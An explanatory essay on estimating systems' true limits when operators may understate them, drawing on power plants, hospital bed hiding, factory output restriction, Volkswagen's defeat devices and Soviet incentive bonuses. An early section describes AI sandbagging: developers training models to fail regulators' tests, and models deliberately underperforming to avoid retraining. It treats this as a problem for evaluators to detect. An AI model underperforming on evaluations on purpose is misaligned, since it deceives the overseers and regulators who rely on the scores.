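# Finding a system's true limits when the people who run it may understate them

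## What a system's limit is and what it means to understate it

The limit of a technical system is the most it can do before something fails or its output stops rising. Grid planners need to know this limit for power plants, ambulance services for hospital wards and, more recently, regulators for AI models. Outsiders can seldom determine it themselves, so they depend on the operator, the person or team that runs the system and reports on it. For an AI model, the operator is usually the company that developed it. Operators sometimes benefit more from reporting a low figure than a true one.

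Suppose a power plant can deliver 120 megawatts, but its owner tells the grid company it can deliver only 100. The 120 is its actual capability, the best a system can do at a task with the best available methods for drawing performance out of it. Here those methods are clean filters, good fuel and an experienced crew. The 100 is its declared capability, the figure the operator reports. One hot afternoon last August, the plant ran at 108 with dirty filters. That is its shown capability, what a system did in a given test or in ordinary use, and it is already enough to show that 100 is too low. The company's rules let the crew go up to 110, which is the working limit. At 130 the turbine would trip and the plant would stop. The margin is the 20 megawatts between 110 and 130.

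These numbers are easy to confuse. An owner who holds the crew at 110 to spare the turbine may have made a good decision about risk, but that doesn't justify writing down 100. A grid company that discovers the plant can reach 120 still doesn't know whether anyone should run it that hard.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below actual capability, or underreporting it, to gain an advantage. For AI, van der Weij and colleagues define it as strategic underperformance on an evaluation.

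"Strategic" means that whoever is behind the low result expects to gain from it. An owner who hides 20 megawatts in the hope of a subsidy has sandbagged even if the subsidy never arrives. A low reading caused by a broken meter is not sandbagging. "Underperformance" means that shown capability falls well short of actual capability, so nobody can establish it without independent evidence of what the system can do. Researchers have that evidence when they build test models with a password that unlocks full performance, as in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), but a regulator normally doesn't. "Evaluation" restricts the term to tests of what a system can do. This excludes a model's sluggish work for an ordinary customer, though some researchers call that sandbagging too. The wider definition includes reporting because plants and wards often only have to fill in a form, and an owner who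 enters a low figure gets the same result as by underperforming on a test, with less trouble.

An AI model's low score may be intended by its developer or by the model itself. In developer sandbagging, the developer intends it. For example, a company might learn which hacking tasks a regulator uses, train its model to fail exactly those tasks, and release it. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, warns in its guidelines for evaluators that someone may have adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in the test while it keeps most of the relevant abilities. In AI-system sandbagging, the model itself gives wrong answers on purpose because a high score would lead to retraining or restrictions that obstruct whatever goals it has acquired.

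A developer that sandbags has good reason to think the true figure is higher than the one it declares, and an investigator can ask for training records or question the staff. If the model itself sandbags, the developer may know no more than the regulator, so it can honestly declare a figure that is wrong.

Describing a model as having a "strategy" requires care. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. In the sandbagging experiments they review, the models were either told to underperform or given a reason to, so the results show that models can underperform when prompted, but not how often they would do so unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues also warn against reading human motives into a model's output. They compare this to the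 way researchers in the 1970s saw grammar in the signing of chimpanzees they had themselves been prompting.

### Low figures that are not sandbagging

Plenty of low figures come from honest error. A sensor drifts, or a scoring script marks correct answers wrong.

A second source is under-elicitation, which is a low result caused by too little work to draw out a system's full performance. For an AI model, that work, called elicitation, means better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. Much of it goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. METR gives examples of what it calls spurious failures. A bug in the harness may cut off the task instructions. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused, or do part of the task and suggest that someone else finish it. These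 failures can drastically lower a score while providing almost no evidence about the model's ability, and a bug fix or a little training removes them.

A tester who leaves such failures in place can produce a low figure without anyone intending it. A developer who wants a low figure can stop looking for better prompts once the score is well below a threshold. This form of developer sandbagging takes very little effort, and from outside it looks just like haste. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models lists under-elicitation and deception by the model as separate risks, with sandbagging as the example of deception. Its *Safety and Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, commits developers to minimising both. It also commits them to giving evaluation teams the engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially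 lower capability estimates.

Engineers routinely make allowances for safety. An owner who reports "120, but we run it at 110 because the turbine is old" has not understated the limit, because the reader can see the allowance and add it back. This becomes a problem when the owner subtracts the allowance without saying so and the grid company, unaware, takes off another tenth for safety.

For dangerous capabilities in AI, however, the cautious estimate is the higher one. METR asks evaluators to declare that any safety margin they used is large enough that their projection of what the model could do with more elicitation will not significantly underestimate the truth. The Code likewise calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when a developer argues that a new model is no riskier than an older one already judged acceptable. So a developer that lowers its model's score on a weapons-related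 test cannot justify this as caution, because a cautious developer would err toward a higher score.

### Why actual capability is hard to pin down

The phrase "the best a system can do with the best methods available" leaves a lot unspecified, such as whether the plant can sustain 120 for ten minutes or for a month. An AI model's limit depends on resources far more than the plant's does.

A language model assigns some probability to almost any string of text, so in a strict mathematical sense it can write nearly anything, including proofs that nobody has found. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget. Some behaviours appear reliably on a single attempt, some are rare but appear in many attempts, and some require a long chain of individually unlikely steps.

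Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2 attempts out of 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 2% for one attempt and about 87% for a hundred. If the user can easily recognise a correct answer, by running the code or checking the proof, 87% is the fair measure of the model's capability. Otherwise, the user can't tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. Li and Liu argue that reach is always relative to a model, a way of sampling, a scoring signal and a computing budget. A capability figure is therefore incomplete without a stated budget.

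Further training raises a nastier problem. Fine-tuning, a relatively short round of extra training on examples of the task, is a powerful way to bring out a hidden skill, but enough of it will also teach a skill that was never there. (Cleaning a plant's filters reveals capacity. Installing a second turbine adds it.) Li and Liu draw the line at reach: training elicits when it shifts probability among behaviours the model could already produce in practice, and creates when it brings new ones within range. One common form of training rewards good answers while a penalty keeps the model close to its original state. The optimal result then has this form:

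q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward for the answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If the right answer starts at 1% and a wrong one at 99%, they become equally likely when the right answer's advantage in reward, divided by β, reaches the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. Slightly beyond that point, the right answer dominates. On a chart this would look like a new skill, although the model had it all along. Multiplication doesn't help an answer whose starting probability is effectively zero, so the trainer has to bring in something from outside, such as worked examples from a stronger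 model. Li and Liu concede that their notion of reach has no unique estimator, so it clarifies the question but doesn't settle many cases.

Before any training, a model with a hidden capability can score the same as a model that lacks it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much the training data has to supply. The method is to train the model on examples one at a time, record its error in predicting each correct label (in bits) before it trains on that example, subtract the finished model's average error on fresh examples, and add up the differences. Suppose the error starts 2 bits above its final level. If it reaches that level after ten examples, the total is at most 20 bits; if it declines evenly over a thousand, the total is about 1,000. A small total suggests that the model already had the skill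 but doesn't prove it, because a single example can sometimes resolve many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule. The paper shows this with a toy model and refers to a companion paper for results from real training runs. The distinction matters in practice because people with little data or computing power may be able to unlock a hidden capability, but would find it harder to teach the model a new one.

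Nobody can try every method, so evaluators need a substitute for actual capability, usually what a well-resourced actor could get out of the system in a set time. For the plant, that might be the output a competent crew can hold for four hours in ordinary August heat with the fuel on site. For an AI model, evaluators specify the actor, the budget and the number of weeks. METR tries to estimate the capabilities likely to be accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Under the Code of Practice, elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could manage, and at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. But misusers may have a stolen or openly released model for years, during which methods improve, so the figure goes out of date even if the model never changes.

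Sources disagree about whether testing gives an upper or a lower bound on what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve, including in the hands of a human adversary who modifies it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats evaluation results as lower bounds. The second description fits the raw result better, because a genuine success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure proves little without an argument that the testers tried at least as hard as anybody later will. For this reason, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and would ideally have another team try to improve it. When METR wrote these guidelines, it described them as "somewhat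 informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

### The Volkswagen case

The best-known example of machines behaving differently when tested involves overstating performance rather than understating it. Volkswagen and its sister brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that turned the full emissions controls on only when it recognised an emissions test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The software detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed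 that test and road emissions differed. Volkswagen at first denied using such a device, then admitted it in September 2015, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. It pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017).

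These cars looked better in the test than on the road, which is the opposite of sandbagging, although people sometimes cite the case as an example of it. The test arguably measured the engines' capability correctly, since they could run cleaner and did so in the laboratory, but the regulator needed to know whether they *would* run that way in traffic. As in sandbagging, the behaviour depended on being tested. Comparing tested with untested behaviour exposed this, and the same check can be used to look for sandbagging.

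A difference between the two does not prove intent, though. In July 2026 Judge Sara Cockerill of the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample vehicles from other carmakers. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that she held that a defeat device must have an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the controls work differently when it senses the test. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) reports that the court rejected the claimants' argument that emissions should barely differ in and out of the test, but found against certain Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën vehicles, and that appeals are likely. The definition of sandbagging likewise requires both a gap and a purpose, but even an unintended gap harms anyone who has to rely on the figure.

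### What a low figure costs

Declaring too low a limit can be dangerous, even if it looks modest or merely wasteful. If engineers choose cables and breakers for a plant declared at 100 megawatts, the line isn't protected when the plant produces 120. AI developers likewise use capability results to decide how closely to guard a model against theft and whom to give access. If those results are only lower bounds, protective measures have to go beyond them, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concedes that nobody can be certain how far. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) adds that rules built on evaluations may systematically underestimate models if the models can underperform on purpose. Random errors tend to cancel out over many tests, but these errors would add up because they all point the same way.

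Understating a limit also denies people help that the system could have given. A ward that could staff 24 beds but reports 20 sends four patients to another hospital. A grid company that is 15 megawatts short on a winter evening cuts off power to a district while 20 megawatts of unreported capacity sit idle.

Planners are the last to receive the false number, and they use it for the longest time. They may build a plant the region doesn't need or overlook the one it already has. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists risk forecasting, deployment and governance among the decisions that deliberate underperformance distorts. The distortion can outlast the sandbagging. If a developer understates the abilities of three models in a row and reports the fourth accurately, a forecaster who plots the four scores will see a sudden jump in ability that is mostly a change in reporting.

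## Who gains from a low figure and how it is produced

Anyone trying to find a system's real limit should begin by listing the people who supply or shape the declared figure and what each gains if it is low. The list is often longer than expected. At the power plant, the owner signs the declaration, but the shift crew run the test, an engineer picks the day for it, the manufacturer stamped a rating on the turbine years ago, and someone in an office turns all this into one number. On a hospital ward, almost everyone may belong on the list. *Inside 'bed management'*, an ethnography of a UK hospital, found that nurses at every level helped manage beds, so the person who reports a free bed may also have to look after the patient who fills it.

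### What each person gains

The crew may want an easier target. If next year's target is based on this year's output, a good year makes the next one harder, which economists call the ratchet effect. A nurse near the end of a shift has less work if a bed stays empty for two more hours. A charge nurse may want to keep a bed free for a patient who deteriorates overnight. An AI developer may face lighter rules if its model scores below a threshold.

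The plant's owner may understate its capacity to raise the price of electricity. Suppose the owner of the 120-megawatt plant has 500 megawatts across all its plants, and electricity sells at $50 per megawatt-hour. Selling everything brings in $25,000 an hour. If hiding 20 megawatts raises the price to $60, the remaining 480 bring in $28,800, and the owner also saves some fuel. Even ignoring fuel, hiding the 20 megawatts is profitable if the price rises by more than about 4%. An owner with only the one plant would need a rise of more than 20%, so the investigator should find out what else the owner owns.

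Some people prefer a low figure without any scheme behind it. An engineer who delivers 115 megawatts has to explain the shortfall after declaring 120, but gets no complaints after declaring 100. If the crew, the engineer and the office each subtract 5% for this reason, 120 megawatts becomes 103, even though each of them has understated the figure only slightly.

The list should also include what people gain from a high figure. An owner who is paid for available capacity has a reason to overstate it, and a hospital may want to look able to take profitable patients. Where the motives conflict, the figure could be wrong in either direction. The investigator needs to check the numbers of anyone with a motive against a source that person doesn't control, though a motive isn't evidence that anyone acted on it.

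### How the low figure arises

The simplest way to produce a low figure is to make a false statement, like the plant owner's declaration of 100. Such a statement usually contradicts a record that somebody kept for another purpose, such as a fuel receipt, an invoice or last August's meter reading of 108.

A declared fault is harder to deal with because machines do break. A power plant's owner may report a leaking boiler tube and take 20 megawatts off the plant's stated capacity, or a hospital ward may report that a bed is awaiting cleaning. A real fault normally leaves records of a repair order, a delivery of parts and hours of labour. Missing paperwork is a clue that the report may be false, and so are faults that appear mainly when prices are high, as with the false outages some power plants have reported. The timing alone proves little, though, because old equipment also fails more often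 under heavy load.

People can also produce a low figure by working slowly. A crew that could bring the plant to full load in an hour takes three, or a clerk who could process 60 forms stops at 40. Athletes who deliberately do badly on a baseline test use much the same method. The output of people who aren't holding back varies with the weather, the materials and their health, so a figure that is nearly the same every day is worth checking, especially if people are idle at the end of the shift.

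The people running a test can also lower the result by choosing unfavourable conditions. A gas turbine produces less power in hot weather because hot air is thinner, so an owner who wants a low result can schedule the test for the hottest afternoon and leave the filters dirty. The result will be low even though every reading is correct. The test log should give the date, the air temperature and the state of the equipment, and the investigator can compare these with an ordinary week and ask who chose the day. There may be a good reason for testing in the heat, such as a grid company's need to plan for August, but that wouldn't justify leaving the filters dirty.

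When testing effort is weak, the testers stop early, even though the test conditions may be fine. The crew raises the load to 100, sees nothing wrong and records 100 as the limit. For an AI model this is called under-elicitation, and the clearest sign is a score that was still rising when the testers stopped, with much of the time or computing budget unused. An investigator who sees only the final score will miss this, but can ask for the results of every attempt.

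Finally, the operator may never run the system near its limit. For example, a ward that could staff 24 beds may never have held more than 20 patients because the admissions office has never sent more. "We have never had more than 20" is then true, but it doesn't show whether the ward could take another patient. In such cases, the output record flattens at the working limit, with no failures or near misses above it, whereas a system that has reached its true limit tends to show some sign of strain. This may be the most common source of low figures. It requires no dishonesty, although an operator who benefits from the low figure has little reason to try for more.

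### Factory workers who held back

Slow work is the form that researchers have observed most closely, because a few of them sat in the workshop or took jobs there.

The classic case comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago. *Management and the Worker* (1939), by Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson, describes fourteen men whom the company moved into a separate room, the Bank Wiring Observation Room, from November 1931 to May 1932. Nine of them connected wires to banks of terminals for telephone exchanges, three soldered the connections and two inspected the work. An observer sat in the room and recorded what the men did, while an interviewer talked to them outside it. The company paid them largely by the group's output, so a man who worked faster raised everyone's earnings, and the men had a reason to urge one another on.

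The company's target was 7,312 connections a day, but the men had settled on roughly 6,000 to 6,600 as a proper day's work. Once a man was sure of reaching that number, he slowed down or stopped. If he went much faster, the others called him a "speed king" or punched him hard on the upper arm, which they called "binging". They also called a man who did far too little a "chiseler", because he lived off the others' work, and a man who told a supervisor anything that could hurt a colleague a "squealer". The punch was hardly a serious threat, but the men spent all day in the same room, and being on bad terms with everyone in it was a real punishment.

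The men also adjusted the figures they reported. A man who had wired more than usual on Tuesday could report some of it as Wednesday's work, so the company's output records looked steadier than the observer's counts. Men also claimed allowances for time they said they had lost to faults or shortages. The company therefore lacked an accurate record of what the men produced, and it didn't know how much they could produce.

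Tests of the wiremen's ability strengthen the case that the differences in output had little to do with skill. The slowest of the nine men ranked first in intelligence and third in dexterity. So small a sample is suggestive at best, but an employer who judged ability by output would have badly underestimated him.

The men's reasons are less clear. They said that higher output would lead the company to cut the rate or lay somebody off. Roethlisberger and Dickson doubted this explanation, partly because the men had never experienced such a cut, and thought the norm mainly protected the group against outside interference. Their doubt seems hasty, because the study took place during the worst of the Depression, when a worker didn't need personal experience of a rate cut to fear for his job. The study also covers only one room for about six months, with an observer present.

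Donald Roy studied the problem as one of the workers. For *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), he operated a drill in an American machine shop for almost a year in 1944 and 1945. He kept a daily record of his own output and what people said, but didn't tell his colleagues he was studying them. The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed a minimum of 85 cents an hour. His fellow operators soon warned him never to turn in more than $1.25 worth of work an hour, because management would then re-time the job and cut the price paid per piece.

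These two numbers lead operators to hold back in two ways. On a well-priced job, the operator works up to the quota and then stops. If he can earn $2 an hour, he reaches $10, the quota for an eight-hour day, in five hours and idles for the other three. Roy called this quota restriction. On a badly priced job, where even hard work would earn only 80 cents an hour, the operator gets 85 cents whatever he does, so he may as well take it easy. Roy called this goldbricking. His own hourly earnings fell into two clusters, one around the quota and another below the guaranteed minimum, so how capable he looked on the same drill depended on the price of the job.

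Roy concluded that keeping to a quota was only one of several kinds of restriction, and that the group was "restricting production day in and day out". The two clusters are probably the most useful finding for an investigator, because a person's limit doesn't normally change with the pay scale. But Roy was a newcomer to the trade and could measure lost output properly only for himself, in one shop during a wartime boom, so his figures can't be applied to factories in general.

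Both studies also depend on a judgment about how much the workers should have produced. Tom Lupton, who spent six months as a factory worker in two locations in 1955 and 1956, worried that earlier research favoured management by taking its goals for granted, according to the Talking About Organizations account of his book *On the Shop Floor*. His concern was justified, because a pace that a man can hold for an hour may injure him over ten years. If management's target ignores this, some of what looks like restriction is an accurate report of a sustainable limit. The investigator has to specify how long workers must sustain a pace before judging whether they are holding back.

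### Hidden hospital beds

Hospital staff can understate capacity by as little as one bed. Emergency departments often hold admitted patients until a ward bed is ready, a practice called boarding. Sometimes a bed is already free, but ward staff have hidden it by reporting it as occupied or dirty, or by keeping it reserved before anyone needs it, which is known as bed hiding.

*How Hospitals Are Killing E.R. Patients* (Meisel and Pines, 2008) describes a hypothetical nurse who gets a call about a clean bed. The nurse has twenty things to do before the shift ends in two hours, the new patient brings no extra pay, and nobody measures how long patients wait downstairs, so the nurse says the bed isn't ready. Meisel and Pines, both emergency physicians, add that the hospital may also gain from boarding, which means keeping admitted patients in the emergency room, because patients who arrive for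 planned procedures tend to have better insurance than those who come through the emergency room. In an account published by the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), an emergency physician describes a 70-bed department that continually held ten to thirty admitted patients for between 7 and 72 hours. The physician suspected that the causes included nurses keeping back clean beds to avoid another patient, and "dead beds" held for trauma cases that might never arrive.

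Every hour that a free bed upstairs stays hidden takes away nearly an hour of bed time in the emergency department, because an admitted patient stays there and needs a nurse's attention. Suppose a department has 30 beds and each new patient needs one for four hours. It can treat 180 patients a day. If admitted patients always occupy ten of those beds, it can treat 120. The rest wait, and some leave without seeing a doctor. *Reduced Functional Bed Capacity Due to Inpatient Boarding* reports that the share of patients who did so rose from 4.4% in January 2020 to 10.0% in December 2021 at the 95th percentile of US hospitals. Those figures cover the pandemic and every cause of crowding, so nobody can tell from them how much of the rise, if any, came from hidden beds.

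Nobody seems to know how common bed hiding is, either. The encyclopedia account of it leads back to two sources. One is a newspaper article, *Patients Wait for Hours in Hallways; Strain Felt Throughout State* (Katz, 2006). It quotes Victor Morris, who managed beds at Yale-New Haven Hospital, as saying that software displaying the status of every bed "prevents 'bed hiding'". Morris also said that the practice was rare there and usually unintentional, and the article gives no count from before or after the software arrived. The other source is a review for the US health department, *A Literature Review* (Bender, Pande and Ludwig, 2008). Its only sentence on the subject says that nurses may hide beds because of an "already overwhelming work load". The newspaper article had used those same words when reporting a doctor's remark about slow cleaning, so the review may be repeating the article,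 in which case the two sources are one. Meisel and Pines call the practice "more common than you think" but offer no number. Bed hiding plausibly happens, since several people who work in hospitals describe it independently and the motive is obvious, but this evidence doesn't support any estimate of how many beds are involved.

An empty bed can also mislead an observer. *Reducing Crowding in Emergency Departments With Early Prediction of Hospital Admission* puts average occupancy at about 40% in rural US hospitals and 65% in urban ones, so boarding rarely means that every bed in the hospital is full. But a bed without a nurse can't take a patient, so it shouldn't be counted as hidden capacity. Sometimes a staffed bed stays empty because staff are waiting for each other. In the interviews reported in *Exploration of clinicians' decision-making regarding transfer of patient care*, a bed manager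 complained of empty beds on an assessment unit while patients sat in the emergency department. A nurse coordinator on the unit said she had called for those patients, but they still took a while to come up.

Better tracking appears to help. A medical centre in southern Taiwan used to assign beds by telephoning the wards to ask which patients were leaving. In 2017 it introduced a system that gathered this information automatically, alerted the cleaners and showed when they had finished. *Impact of New Bed Assignment Information System* (Yun, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared 44,909 emergency visits in 2016 with the same number in 2018, matched on age, illness and other characteristics. Based on weekly median lengths of stay, and after allowing for the existing trend, admitted patients' time in the emergency department fell by 2.82 hours, against 0.17 hours for patients who went home. One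 would expect this difference if the system worked, because the admitted patients were the ones waiting for beds. However, the study had no comparison hospital, and the centre had introduced other measures against crowding. The system also removed several honest delays, including slow cleaning and unanswered phones, so it would have shortened waits even if no nurse had ever hidden a bed.

Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England planned to go further and remove the ward's report from the process. *Live bed state* describes staff scanning a barcode on the patient's wristband and another at the bed, which automatically updates the bed's status. Bush, a medical director at Leeds, wrote it on the website of a barcode standards organisation and described benefits he expected, so it isn't evidence of results. A nurse who wants two quiet hours could presumably still scan a departing patient late, but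 a scan, unlike a telephone report, leaves a time that somebody can check against pharmacy or porters' records.

Meisel and Pines wanted hospitals to disclose how long admitted patients wait. Connecticut now has a public dashboard on boarding, which Connecticut Public (2026) reported on in January. By April, Connecticut Public could compare hospitals. At Hartford Hospital, 62% of admitted patients had boarded, for an average of 8.9 hours. Hartford said it was adding beds. Numbers like these give a hospital's managers a reason to look for hidden beds, though they can't tell from a long wait whether there are any.

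### When the hidden reserve is the only slack

A charge nurse may hide a spare bed to protect patients rather than to avoid work. Katz quotes an emergency physician, Phillip Brewer, who said that hospitals had once accepted 87% occupancy but that financial pressure had pushed them closer to 95%. In a 400-bed hospital, going from 87% to 95% reduces the number of empty beds from 52 to 20. If managers fill every empty bed they know about, the only beds left for a bad night are the ones they don't know about. On this view, an investigator who exposes the nurse's spare bed may make the hospital less safe.

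Resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with surprises, offers some theoretical support for this defence. David Woods, one of the field's founders, and his collaborators use the term "margin of maneuver" for the cushion of possible actions and extra resources that lets a system keep working when demand jumps. This differs from the margin between a working limit and the point of failure, since a ward can be well below the point of collapse and still have no spare nurse to send anywhere. A unit can stretch for a while under rising demand, but then it has to reorganise or it fails. Resilience engineers call a unit with no cushion left brittle, and even a small shock to it may set off a chain of failures.

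But the same researchers consider bed hiding a bad way to keep a cushion. *Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, draws on studies of how emergency departments deal with the rest of the hospital. It calls a strategy defensive when a unit protects itself by restricting another unit or borrowing its cushion. In one hospital, intensive care refused or delayed emergency patients until their laboratory work was done, possibly because of a rule requiring one nurse for each patient. The emergency department had to look after them in the meantime, and research links such delays to worse outcomes for critically ill patients. Emergency departments also retaliate, and one moved admitted patients into the corridors of the inpatient wards without asking. Stephens and colleagues argue that such moves at best shift the same total cushion around the hospital, and at worst set units against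 each other and shrink the total.

A hospital can lose usable beds when each ward keeps a private reserve. Suppose four wards each hide one bed, and on any night each ward has a one-in-ten chance of needing it, independently of the others. If they shared only two beds instead, they would run short when three or more wards needed one on the same night. The probability of that is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037, or about one night in 270. Sharing would free the other two beds for patients who are waiting now. However, this estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the wards' needs are independent. In a flu epidemic, all four wards may need a bed at once, and sharing two would leave two patients without one.

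A hidden bed also helps only if the person who knows about it is on duty and chooses to release it. An ambulance dispatcher can't send a patient to it, and a planner can't count it when deciding how many nurses to call in for the weekend. Most of the emergencies that justify the reserve require several units to act together, and a bed that only one unit knows about is least useful then.

Hospitals can keep slack openly. Katz reported that Yale-New Haven left room for "overflow beds" on every floor, for example by keeping the third place in a three-bed room empty. Stephens and colleagues describe an emergency department that gave up one of its five treatment areas for boarded patients. The inpatient services agreed to staff it, so both they and the department could use the space. Many departments also have escalation policies, which Back, Ross and colleagues describe in *Emergency Department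 Escalation in Theory and Practice* as plans for a sudden rise in demand or loss of capacity. A ward can likewise report "24 beds, of which two are for surges" and keep its slack without hiding it.

The nurse may still be right that secrecy protects the two beds. Stephens and colleagues admit that a defensive strategy might sometimes lead to a better outcome overall, and leave the question to future research. They also warn that closer monitoring could encourage units to cheat. An investigator who finds a hidden reserve should therefore correct the declared figure, but should also ask what the ward was holding the bed for and what will happen to it once the managers know, because if they fill it the next morning, the ward will learn to hide the next one better.

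## Rewarding accurate reports of capacity

Soviet planners faced the hidden-bed problem across a whole economy. They set each state enterprise an output target and paid a bonus for meeting it, so factory managers benefited from persuading planners that their factories could produce very little. In 1971 the planners began to replace this bonus with one that paid managers most for declaring what their factories could really do. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the economist Martin Weitzman explained why the new bonus should encourage honest figures and which problem it only partly solved.

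### Two ways a target lowers the figure

Suppose a plant can produce 120 units a year, and its manager is paid under the old kind of bonus: 1,000 roubles for meeting the target, plus 7 for each unit above it or minus 13 for each unit below. If the planners set the target at 120, the manager gets 1,000. If the manager talks them down to 100, the same 120 units bring in 1,140. Weitzman calls this incentive to understate capacity the static problem. Planners who know about it have to hire expert assessors, and then both sides argue over the target.

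Over time, the problem is the ratchet effect, in which exceeding a target can lead to higher targets later. A manager who produces 120 against a target of 100 earns 1,140 roubles this year but may face a target of 120 in later years. A manager who produces only 100 earns 140 roubles less this year but keeps the target at 100.

The static problem leads managers to understate their capability, and the ratchet effect leads them to show less of it in their output. When a manager does both, an investigator will find the understatement harder to detect because the output record agrees with the low declaration. Excessive targets also do harm, since a manager who is bound to miss one may prefer to miss by a lot so that the planners lower the next.

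Planners could instead abolish targets and pay a flat rate for each unit. Weitzman thinks this might work where nobody needs to plan, but a factory waiting for steel has to know roughly how much is coming. Too little can be a disaster, and an unexpected surplus is practically worthless. A grid company likewise needs to know today how much power a plant can deliver tomorrow. Under a flat rate, the plant's owner has little reason to lie about that amount, but also little reason to work it out.

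### The scheme of 1971

The new bonus has three stages. The planners begin by naming a tentative target T₀ and a bonus B₀ for meeting it, along with three rates, α, β and γ. The manager then chooses the real target T, which may be higher or lower than the tentative one, and the planned bonus changes by β for each unit of difference:

planned bonus = B₀ + β(T − T₀)

At the end of the year, the planners compare the actual output y with the target the manager chose:

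final bonus = planned bonus + α(y − T), if y is at least T

final bonus = planned bonus − γ(T − y), if y is less than T

A unit that the manager promises and delivers earns β, a unit delivered without a promise earns α, and a unit promised but not delivered costs γ. The scheme works only if α < β < γ. The official instructions required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above it.

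Suppose the tentative target is 100 and the bonus for meeting it is 1,000 roubles, with α = 7, β = 10 and γ = 13, the smallest gaps that the instructions allowed. The manager knows that the plant can produce exactly 120. Declaring 120 pays 1,000 + 10 × 20 = 1,200. Declaring 100 and then producing 120 pays 1,000 + 7 × 20 = 1,140, and declaring 130 pays 1,300 − 13 × 10 = 1,170. Every unit of error in either direction costs the manager 3 roubles, so the manager earns the most by declaring the true capacity, even if the planners don't know what it is.

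However, the manager still gains from a lower tentative target. If the planners had started from 80 with the same bonus of 1,000, an honest declaration of 120 would have paid 1,400. Each unit cut from the tentative target earns the manager 10 roubles, more than the same cut in the target earned under the old bonus. The haggling can therefore move to the meetings before the planners set T₀. The planners can prevent this only by basing the tentative target on something the manager doesn't control, such as the output of similar plants.

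### When the manager isn't sure

Real managers don't know next year's output exactly, because coal can arrive late and machines can break. Weitzman therefore asks which target gives the highest expected bonus, and finds a simple answer.

Consider a manager who is thinking of raising the target by one unit. If output turns out high enough to cover it, that unit earns β instead of α, a gain of β − α. If output falls short, the manager gains β for the promise but pays γ for breaking it, a loss of γ − β. Let p be the probability of meeting the target. It pays to keep raising the target until the expected gain and the expected loss are equal:

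p(β − α) = (1 − p)(γ − β)

Solving for p gives

p = (γ − β)/(γ − α)

With rates of 7, 10 and 13, this is 3/6, or one half, so the manager declares the median, which output is as likely to exceed as to miss. If any output between 100 and 140 seems equally likely, the manager declares 120.

A grid company has little use for a figure that the plant misses half the time. If γ rises to 30 while the other two rates stay the same, p becomes 20/23, or about 0.87, and the same manager with the same beliefs now declares about 105. The manager is still reporting honestly, and the planners can tell how cautious the figure is because they set the rates.

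Managers who dislike risk will set even lower targets. Someone who has already spent next year's bonus, for example, would mind losing 100 roubles more than they would enjoy gaining 100. Weitzman shows that for such managers the formula gives only the minimum chance of meeting the target. Planners who don't know how strongly the manager dislikes risk can conclude that the plant will meet the target at least 87% of the time, but they can't tell how much more often.

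Weitzman advises basing each rate on what a unit is worth to everyone else. β should reflect the value of a unit that people were told to expect, α the value of one that arrives unannounced, and γ the loss when an expected unit doesn't arrive. That loss is large for raw materials and basic parts, since one missing delivery can stop several factories further down the line. It would also be large for a power plant on a winter evening. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

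A high penalty also affects how hard people run the plant. In an extension of the model, the manager can make up a shortfall through extra effort. Suppose γ is 30, but the manager can always produce another unit at a personal cost equivalent to 13 roubles. A sensible manager would make the effort rather than pay the penalty, so 13 replaces 30 in the formula and the declared figure goes back up to 120. In the bad half of cases, the manager then pushes output up to 120 anyway. This is good for planners who want a dependable number. It's less good if the extra effort means skipping maintenance or running a turbine too hot, which a model with only output and effort can't show.

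The same method can also produce honest estimates of cost. Weitzman gives the example of a government that hires a firm to build a pilot breeder reactor, mainly to learn what such a reactor costs. If the firm bears part of any overrun and keeps a smaller part of any saving, it has a reason to start with a high estimate, much as the factory manager starts with a low one. Treating cost as negative output and applying the three rates would induce the firm to give its best estimate at the start, before the government makes decisions based on it.

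### Why next year still matters

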